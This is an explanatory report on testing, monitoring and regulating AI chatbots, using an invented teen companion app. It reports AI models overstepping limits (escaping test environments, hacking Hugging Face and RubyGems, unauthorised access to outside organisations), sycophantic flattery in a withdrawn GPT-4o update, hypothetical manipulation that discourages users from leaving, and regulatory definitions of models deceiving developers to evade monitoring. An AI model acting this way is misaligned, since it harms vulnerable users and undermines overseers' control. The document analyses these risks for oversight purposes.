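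Clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between their grader and individual clinicians, and only 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange. The grader was therefore about as reliable as a second clinician, but a single rating from either is not reliable enough to depend on. For the most serious failures, a firm should have several clinicians read the conversation and discuss any disagreement.

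### What a clean result proves

Suppose Mia passes all 3,000 of its crisis tests. If the tests are independent and its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%. The true rate could be higher, but Mia would then have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

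The last column of the table applies the bound to a large service with 40,000 crisis conversations a month.

| Tests | Failures found | 95% upper bound | Failures a month that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 63 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | Fewer than 1 |

Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex test with several turns. That may be enough to compare two models, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, as the first row shows. To show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 conversations, the firm would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A computer can generate that many, but a clinician spending ten minutes on each would need 50,000 hours to check them.

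The grader's mistakes weaken the result further. If it catches only 77% of failures, finding none in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.13%, or 52 failures a month.

A bigger problem is that simulated conversations aren't independent. Cantor and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of the six most dangerous questions 100 times through the API. It never directly answered three of them, but it answered each of the other three at least 90 times. A tester who had chosen only the first three would have had 300 clean results and an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, even though the model would have failed almost every time on any of the others.

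Statisticians can adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is how closely the repeats resemble each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues found an r of 0.75 for their risk scores. That figure comes from several chatbots and a ten-point scale, so it is only a rough guide to Mia's passes and failures.

If the firm ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, its 3,000 tests would give only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 7.5%. If it ran 300 scenarios ten times each, they would give as much as about 387, and the bound would be 0.8%. Adding new scenarios therefore lowers the bound much more than repeating existing ones. Both bounds are still optimistic, because one language model playing all the users will give them similar habits.

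The tests aren't representative. OpenAI chooses conversations that are likely to go wrong, and warns that its error rates don't reflect ordinary use. It reports that GPT-5 met its standard in 91% of difficult self-harm conversations, but this doesn't mean that the model fails in 9% of all self-harm conversations with the public. If a firm tests mostly easy cases, its failure rate will look too low.

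Real conversations are more representative but contain few crises. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found no case in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. This result is compatible with such failures in up to 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and finding no failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 46% in such conversations.

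### False alarms and missed crises

A more sensitive filter will catch more crises but also flag more users who aren't in danger. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, the same proportion as in Stamatis and colleagues' sample. The detection rates below are invented.

| Filter setting | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of crises, flags 1% of other conversations | 950 | 50 | 990 |
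| Catches 99% of crises, flags 5% of other conversations | 990 | 10 | 4,950 |

The more sensitive setting detects 40 more people in crisis but causes 3,960 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra person detected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing 99 teenagers an unnecessary link to a crisis line does little harm compared with the benefit of reaching one who needs it. Alerting 99 parents would be much worse, since some of those teenagers might never confide in anyone again.

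The firm could therefore use two thresholds. At the lower one, Mia would ask directly whether the user was thinking of suicide and mention 988. Mia would message a parent only if the threat was credible and imminent. If staff review the flagged conversations, their time limits how sensitive the filter can be. Stamatis and colleagues first sent clinicians every conversation that the safety filter had missed but their grader had flagged in at least one of four runs. The clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276 conversations. The researchers later required three flags out of four because the clinicians could not handle so many false alarms.

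An overcautious chatbot can also fail people who are in danger, and a firm that counts every refusal as safe would miss those failures. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. In Cantor and colleagues' tests, Grok never gave a direct answer on its website to a user who described suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, although the same model always did through the API.

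### Choosing a pass mark

The firm should set Mia's pass marks before testing and record its reasons, or it will be tempted to decide that whatever Mia scored was good enough. It needs a separate mark for each kind of failure. The following marks are invented, and the percentages apply to the 95% upper bound, not the observed rate.

| Behaviour | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Encourages suicide or explains a method | No failures in 3,000 conversations across 300 scenarios |
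| Ignores an open statement of suicidal intent | Below 1% |
| Misses an indirect hint | Below 10% |
| Discourages a user from leaving | Below 1% |
| Treats ordinary sadness as an emergency | Below 5% |

In the earlier example, the retrained Mia discouraged testers from leaving in 10 of 1,000 conversations. This rate is 1%, but its upper bound is about 1.7%, so Mia would fail. After retraining Mia again, the firm should test it on new scenarios, since a model can learn to handle the old ones without becoming safer in general.

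The firm should also work out how many people each mark would affect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate applied to Mia and all 800,000 of its EU users opened the app every week, about 1,200 people a week would have such conversations. At a 1% failure rate, Mia would fail to respond to the signs from about 12 of them.

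The firm could hardly defend that number without a second safeguard. In the Ash study, the chatbot provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the separate filter missed. Two safeguards can therefore work much better than one, though both may miss the same subtle hints.

The firm can also check its marks by comparing its chatbot with others. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examines how conversation history affects replies to delusional users. It argues that the safer models set a baseline that future developers should have to meet. The five models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to 404 Media. If the small firm behind the example app can't match the safer models with its 70-billion-parameter model, that is a reason to choose a better model or keep Mia for adults, since the firm's small budget doesn't reduce the risk to a teenager in crisis.

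## Monitoring after release, reporting incidents and reassessing updates

Once a chatbot is public, its developer can collect evidence from complaints, usage records and sometimes news reports, as well as from tests. This is called post-market monitoring. The EU requires it for the most advanced models and for high-risk products, but not for an ordinary companion app. California's rules for companion chatbots focus on what an operator must do when a child is in danger or has come to harm.

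### What the Code requires providers to monitor

Providers that have signed the European Commission's Code of Practice must monitor a model with systemic risk from its release until they withdraw it. If a provider runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model in those products too.

The Code suggests eleven methods, including collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and social media, talking to people the model affects, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The provider must consider the list but doesn't have to use every method.

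After release, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to one the provider has already assessed. The provider may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on matters such as user data. It can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. The Code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators but doesn't specify how many.

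The provider uses what it learns to check its original reasons for releasing the model. For example, the invented laboratory assumed that one manipulative conversation in ten would get past its safeguards, and so estimated that a campaign could change 900 votes. If monitoring shows that one in five gets through, the estimate doubles to 1,800, above the laboratory's limit of 1,000. The laboratory would have to repeat the full assessment, update its Model Report and add safeguards, or else restrict or withdraw the model.

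A provider must also review its whole Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but didn't. In the review, the provider records any occasions when it failed to follow the Framework, and why.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

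Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect data on its performance throughout its life and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The maker of a hiring tool, for instance, might check whether the tool has begun to reject more women, while a laboratory following the Code would look for new dangerous abilities in its model. The provider works from a written monitoring plan. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission proposed giving companies more flexibility by dropping the requirement for a harmonised plan.

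Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If Mia were high-risk, the firm would have to tell the authorities about a death before retraining Mia in such a way.

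Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, but the main rules for those products don't start until August 2028. It is unclear what rules a provider would monitor compliance with until then. The example app is not high-risk, so neither duty applies to its maker.

### Which incidents companies must report

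The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

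California and New York require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, use the same four-part definition:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results;
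- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The table also includes California's rules for companion chatbots, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the text of Adam's Law on CalMatters.

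| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | The same |
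| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
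| SB 243 | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, with the operator's protocols on suicidal thoughts | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | Credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable, if the operator chooses to notify a parent instead of, or as well as, connecting the child to a helpline | Parent with a linked account |
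| Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | Operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with the chatbot | As soon as practicable; keep the relevant records for at least three years | A parent, if practicable and not already notified |
| Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | Somebody outside the company reports an incident involving a child safety risk | No deadline for a reply | The operator, through a public reporting channel |

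Under the Code, the deadline starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report can leave out the root cause. The provider sends updates at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

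The Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the yearly reports under SB 243, but the figures will be easy to misread because an operator that finds more users in crisis will also report more referrals. Suppose Mia shows a crisis line whenever its filter raises an alarm. With the two invented filter settings from the testing example, it would make 1,940 or 5,940 referrals per 100,000 conversations, and the higher figure comes from the setting that misses fewer crises. SB 243 doesn't require operators to estimate how many crises they missed.

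### A death after conversations with Mia

Suppose a 16-year-old in California dies by suicide on 6 September 2027, after months of conversations with Mia. A week later, his parents write to the firm and enclose screenshots in which Mia agrees that nobody would miss him.

Under Adam's Law, the firm must preserve, in exportable form, any record of his conversations that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. It may not delete his account while it holds those records. The firm has nobody left to notify because the parents already know about the death, and it doesn't have to tell the state.

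In this rule, "based on" probably means that the conversations contributed to the death. It could instead mean that the firm learned of the death from the conversations, but a chatbot company would rarely learn of a death that way, so the rule would then have little purpose. Under the first reading, a firm that denied any contribution could argue that it didn't "know" of such a death and had no duty under this rule. It would still be reckless to delete evidence when a lawsuit was likely.

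The firm may already have deleted the evidence. Notifying a parent of an imminent threat also triggers the duty to keep records, but connecting the child to a helpline seems not to. If Mia connected the boy to 988 in July and the firm deleted conversations after 30 days under its data-protection plan, the July conversation would have been deleted before he died. The firm should therefore keep conversations that trigger a crisis response, store them separately and restrict who can read them.

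The firm's 2028 report under SB 243 will count Mia's 2027 referrals to crisis lines in a total, but it won't include the death. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act applies, because the app's model is too small. Even with a frontier model, this death probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident. The parents can complain to California's attorney general, but the office has until 1 January 2028 to open its reporting channel for companion chatbots. If the user had been 19, Adam's Law would not have required the firm to keep anything.

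If the boy had lived in Spain, the AI Act would not have required anyone to file a report, because the app isn't high-risk and its model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities of fatal accidents that their products cause, so the firm might have had to report under that law, if the law covers downloadable apps.

The result changes if Mia runs on a model with systemic risk whose provider has signed the Code. If the firm forwards the parents' letter to that provider on 20 September, the provider must send the AI Office a first report by 30 September and, if the incident is still unresolved, an update by 28 October. One death is enough to trigger this duty. But the AI Act doesn't require the firm to forward the letter. The provider must tell companies that use its model about any direct reporting channels. It must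 also review media reports, so it might learn of the death from a newspaper if the firm doesn't forward the letter.

### When the model is one cause among several

The boy's death could have many causes, including depression, trouble at school, the model's training, the firm's fine-tuning, Mia's memory and a filter that failed. The European Commission's draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. Several failures can meet this test.

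A malfunction can also cause harm indirectly, through a person's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers. The draft guidance excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but the maker of a companion app should expect lonely teenagers to confide in it. Although the guidance covers only high-risk systems, the Code also includes indirect causes, so a model provider would probably reason in much the same way.

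To find out where Mia's reply came from, the firm could replay the boy's last conversation 100 times each with the original model, the fine-tuned model and the complete app, which adds a persona and memory. Suppose the original model agrees that nobody would miss him in 2 replays, the fine-tuned model in 6 and the complete app in 41. The persona or the memory is then the main source of the problem, and the firm can switch them off one at a time to find out which. The model's provider could argue that its contribution was small, but to know this it would need the transcript, which the firm holds.

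Under the Code, a provider must report a death if it has established a causal link to its model or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". It doesn't have to be certain that the boy would have lived if Mia had replied well, which even a perfect replay couldn't establish. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A history of depression is relevant evidence, but it would not by itself make the suspicion unreasonable. The Code also covers serious harm to mental health. Under the draft guidance, a psychological disease is serious if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, so the illness of a teenager who became too unwell to attend school might qualify.

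### When an update needs a new assessment

Under Adam's Law, an operator must reassess a chatbot before releasing a substantial modification, meaning an update that "materially changes" its functionality or performance. The Code requires a provider to reassess a model when something materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, such as further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, or an incident involving a similar model. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for "materially". Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new transparency report, and publish those criteria in their frameworks.

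**A new persona.** The firm adds Leo, a sarcastic older-brother figure, by rewriting a page of instructions. Leo has the same functions as Mia but may reply differently. If Leo discourages users from leaving in 6% of tests, compared with 1% for Mia, the chatbot's performance has materially changed. Only testing can show this, so the firm should run its crisis and goodbye tests on every new persona. If the results are close to Mia's, one assessment can cover both as comparable chatbots. A new persona in a single app would probably not trigger a reassessment of the underlying model under the Code.

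**Longer memory.** Mia previously kept only short notes, and the firm now lets it recall complete conversations from the past five years. This materially changes what the app can do, so Adam's Law requires a new assessment, even though memory is off for children unless a parent turns it on. If a laboratory gave an advanced model this kind of memory in all its products, it might also have to reassess the model under the Code, for example because the model could now use years of personal details to tailor its persuasion.

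**A swapped model.** The firm replaces the 70-billion-parameter model with a newer one but keeps Mia's name, persona and screen. This is the clearest case for a new assessment, even though users might hardly notice the change, because almost every earlier test result describes a different model. A better benchmark score doesn't change this, since the new model could be better at mathematics but worse at ending a conversation. Under the Code, the new model's provider assesses it if it has systemic risk, and the firm's switch doesn't add to that duty.

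Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update adds half a percentage point to the share of replies that discourage users from leaving, the firm might consider none of them material, but the share would rise from 1% to 7% in a year. The firm should compare each release with the last version it fully assessed, not with the previous month's. The Code's six-monthly report updates partly guard against gradual change in providers' most capable models, but Adam's Law has no such schedule.

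### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to its May 2025 explanation, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

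Adam's Law might not have prevented this. The update would probably count as a substantial modification, but OpenAI could have complied by summarising the evaluations it had, none of which measured sycophancy. The Code might not have required a reassessment, because it is doubtful that flattery is a systemic risk. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

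The maker of the example app could copy both changes and prepare to undo an update quickly. Suppose an automated grader checks 1,000 real goodbyes a week. The firm's data-protection assessment would have to cover this checking. If Mia normally discourages 1% of users from leaving, the grader should find about ten cases a week, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 20. The firm could decide in advance that if the count exceeds 20 in the week after an update, it will restore the previous version before investigating.

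## How authorities and outsiders check the assessments

OpenAI investigated its own failed GPT-4o update and decided how much to tell the public. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand that kind of information from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. It can also test their models, require changes and seek fines. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and the courts do most of the checking.

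### The AI Office's powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office's powers escalate. The Office starts by requesting documents, such as a provider's Model Report. If the response is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must then give access through a programming interface or other technical means, and may have to hand over source code. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Office selects experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

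The Office can also require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also be fined for refusing access to its model or giving a misleading answer to a request.

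The Office has opened three channels for tips, and the European Commission says it will treat the tips confidentially. The first lets anyone complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, the second lets people who work with a provider report violations securely, and the third lets companies that build on a model report its provider. Parents worried about ChatGPT could use the first, but Mia's users would have to go to a national authority. The example app's maker could use the third if its model's provider withheld information that the Act entitles the maker to.

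### The first requests and what followed

The Office sent its first formal requests, dated 24 August, to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the safety questions covered how providers protect their models from security threats, monitor them after release and let outsiders test them. The Office separately pressed providers that had published no summary of their training data.

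The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the Office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. OpenAI and Anthropic were in such talks, and their conduct soon drew most of the attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

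Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

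Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models could limit any such case. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission maintains that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that applying the Office's powers to unreleased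 models raises "complex interpretive questions".

The exemption should matter less if a company had already released the model it was testing. Even for an unreleased model, the Code of Practice requires a provider to confirm its Framework long before most releases, and the Office could ask whether the company followed it. But a signatory's promise under a voluntary code is a weaker basis for a fine than a clear duty in the Act.

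The Office also depends on companies to report incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Outside researchers published details of the attack in September. Tips and outside research may matter as much as the Office's formal powers, because it can't ask about incidents it doesn't know about.

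### Whether 36 people are enough

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández gives a similar figure, 40, for staff working on AI safety. The Code's drafters wanted 100, and the advocacy group Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

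A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the Office could have too few staff to test every model itself. Suppose it takes three people two months to test a model properly for one risk. Testing it for the Code's four compulsory risks would then take 24 person-months. A unit of 36 people has 432 person-months a year, enough to test 18 models if nobody does anything else. If 15 companies each released three advanced models a year, the Office would have to rely on the companies' own tests for most of the 45 models.

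The Scientific Panel can supply the AI Office with experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency is helping by testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the Office's legal powers are sufficient but that it needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

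In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. This seems right, because a staff of 36 can read Model Reports and notice gaps in them but can repeat only a few of the tests.

### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

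In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. It also asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, so a company that had done no such testing would have had to disclose that.

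The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company may replace its model several times in that time, so the findings could describe products that no longer exist. The FTC can still use what it learns to investigate a particular company.

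State attorneys general have gone directly to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say in their complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Bernard and Hendrix. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. None of these allegations has been proved at trial.

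Claims like these depend on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew. OpenAI's best defence would be test results that supported its public statements. But if staff had recorded serious failures while the company advertised the product as safe for teenagers, the states would want to show a jury those records. The example app's maker faces the same risk with the child safety policy it must publish under Adam's Law. The policy would be false if it said that Mia "never" discourages users from leaving while the firm's private assessment recorded a rate of 1%.

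### The assessment as evidence in court

US courts let each side in a lawsuit demand the other's relevant documents, including test results and internal messages, so families and states that sue a company don't have to rely on its summary. A court may let the company withhold some legal advice, but the company usually can't withhold a routine safety test by copying a lawyer into the email.

Suppose testers find in May that Mia agrees with a suicidal user in 12 of 3,000 conversations. The firm retrains it, tests it on new scenarios, finds no failures, and records all this before releasing the app in July. If a user later dies, these records help show that the firm took reasonable care. If the firm had released the app on schedule without fixing the problem, the May results would show that it knew of the danger.

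In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford because managers had gone ahead with production of the Pinto after the company's own crash tests revealed a weakness in its fuel tank.

Californian product law gives a company little reason to think that not testing is safer. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a risk it did not know about if the risk could have been known from the best scientific knowledge available. Researchers have described the harms of companion chatbots and published methods for testing these products, so the example app's maker would struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the risks.

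An assessment can also help defend the product's design. Under one Californian test, once a family shows that a design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The firm would then need to explain why it gave Mia a memory. Test results with memory on and off, and the firm's reasons for its choice, would be much more persuasive than an expert's opinion written after the death. Even with a strong assessment, the firm could still lose, because a jury may disagree with it about how much risk was acceptable.

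In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software released after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It treats medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want the harm to happen, or should have to show what it did to prevent it. If it has to show this, a pre-release assessment is the natural evidence.

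All this gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank writing. But a vague record is a poor defence because it can't show what the company tested. The company would do better to record each serious failure, how it responded, who decided to release the app, and why.

### What independent reviewers have found

Independent reviewers can test an assessment before anyone is hurt, whereas lawsuits test it only afterward. METR has done some of the most detailed reviews, and has examined several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that catastrophic risks from its models are low.

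METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It then reviewed a revised version, which Anthropic sent on 3 March, and published both reviews. METR's later review of the risk that Anthropic's models could automate AI research also has an original and an updated version, and METR expected Anthropic to change its public report accordingly. Reviewers who start before the text is final can therefore help improve an assessment as well as evaluate it.

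Anthropic's next report, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR examined the misalignment section in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

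METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct and the risk was low as of July. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited abilities gets weaker with each release of a more capable model.

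METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The report's overall conclusion may still have been right.

Other reviewers compare many companies but mostly read public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%, which means much of the weakness is common to the whole industry.

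The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that companies had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

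None of these scores measures compliance with the Code of Practice. The index covers much more than the Code does, so the F grades for Mistral and xAI, which have both signed the Code's safety chapter, don't show that they breached it. The institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) did conclude that companies' practices fell below the Code's standard, citing missing thresholds and weak independent oversight. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches public documents to each safety measure in a draft of the Code, but explicitly makes no judgment about legal compliance.

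A low score in these reviews can mean that a company manages risk badly or only that it publishes little. The AI Office is much better placed to tell which, because it receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports. The reviews also focus on catastrophic risks, so a company could do well in most of them without having checked how its chatbot treats vulnerable users, such as a lonely teenager ending a conversation.

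### Regulators, paid auditors and embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the newest kind of outside check. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

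| | AI Office | Paid auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to documents and models, with fines for refusal | Whatever the law or contract provides | Close and continuous, but only as far as the company agrees |
| Independence | Needs no income from the company, but belongs to a political institution | The company chooses and pays the auditor | The company chooses the evaluator and controls its access |
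| Freedom to publish | Must protect confidential information | Often limited to a summary, as under Adam's Law | Publishes its own findings, subject to redactions and sometimes delays |

Outside evaluators are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who work for a public authority and whom a bank can't dismiss because it dislikes their findings. An evaluator that depends on a laboratory's goodwill has a reason to avoid the harshest wording, although METR's October review suggests that this dependence hasn't made METR timid.

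Even when an evaluator is frank, readers can't judge whether the redacted material would change a report's conclusions. METR partly addressed this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and should be standard in evaluators' reports.

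The AI Office has the opposite problem: it has strong legal powers but too few staff to use them often. It could benefit greatly if embedded evaluators were free to send it their unredacted findings. The Office would then know what to investigate, and a company that disputed an evaluator's conclusions would have to argue with an authority that could demand the evidence.

Few small app makers will ever have an embedded evaluator. For a product such as Mia, the most practical outside check needs no privileged access. De Freitas and colleagues measured manipulation in six companion apps by chatting with them and saying goodbye, and a national authority or a consumer group could do the same with Mia. Either could then ask the firm for its assessment and compare it with what they found.
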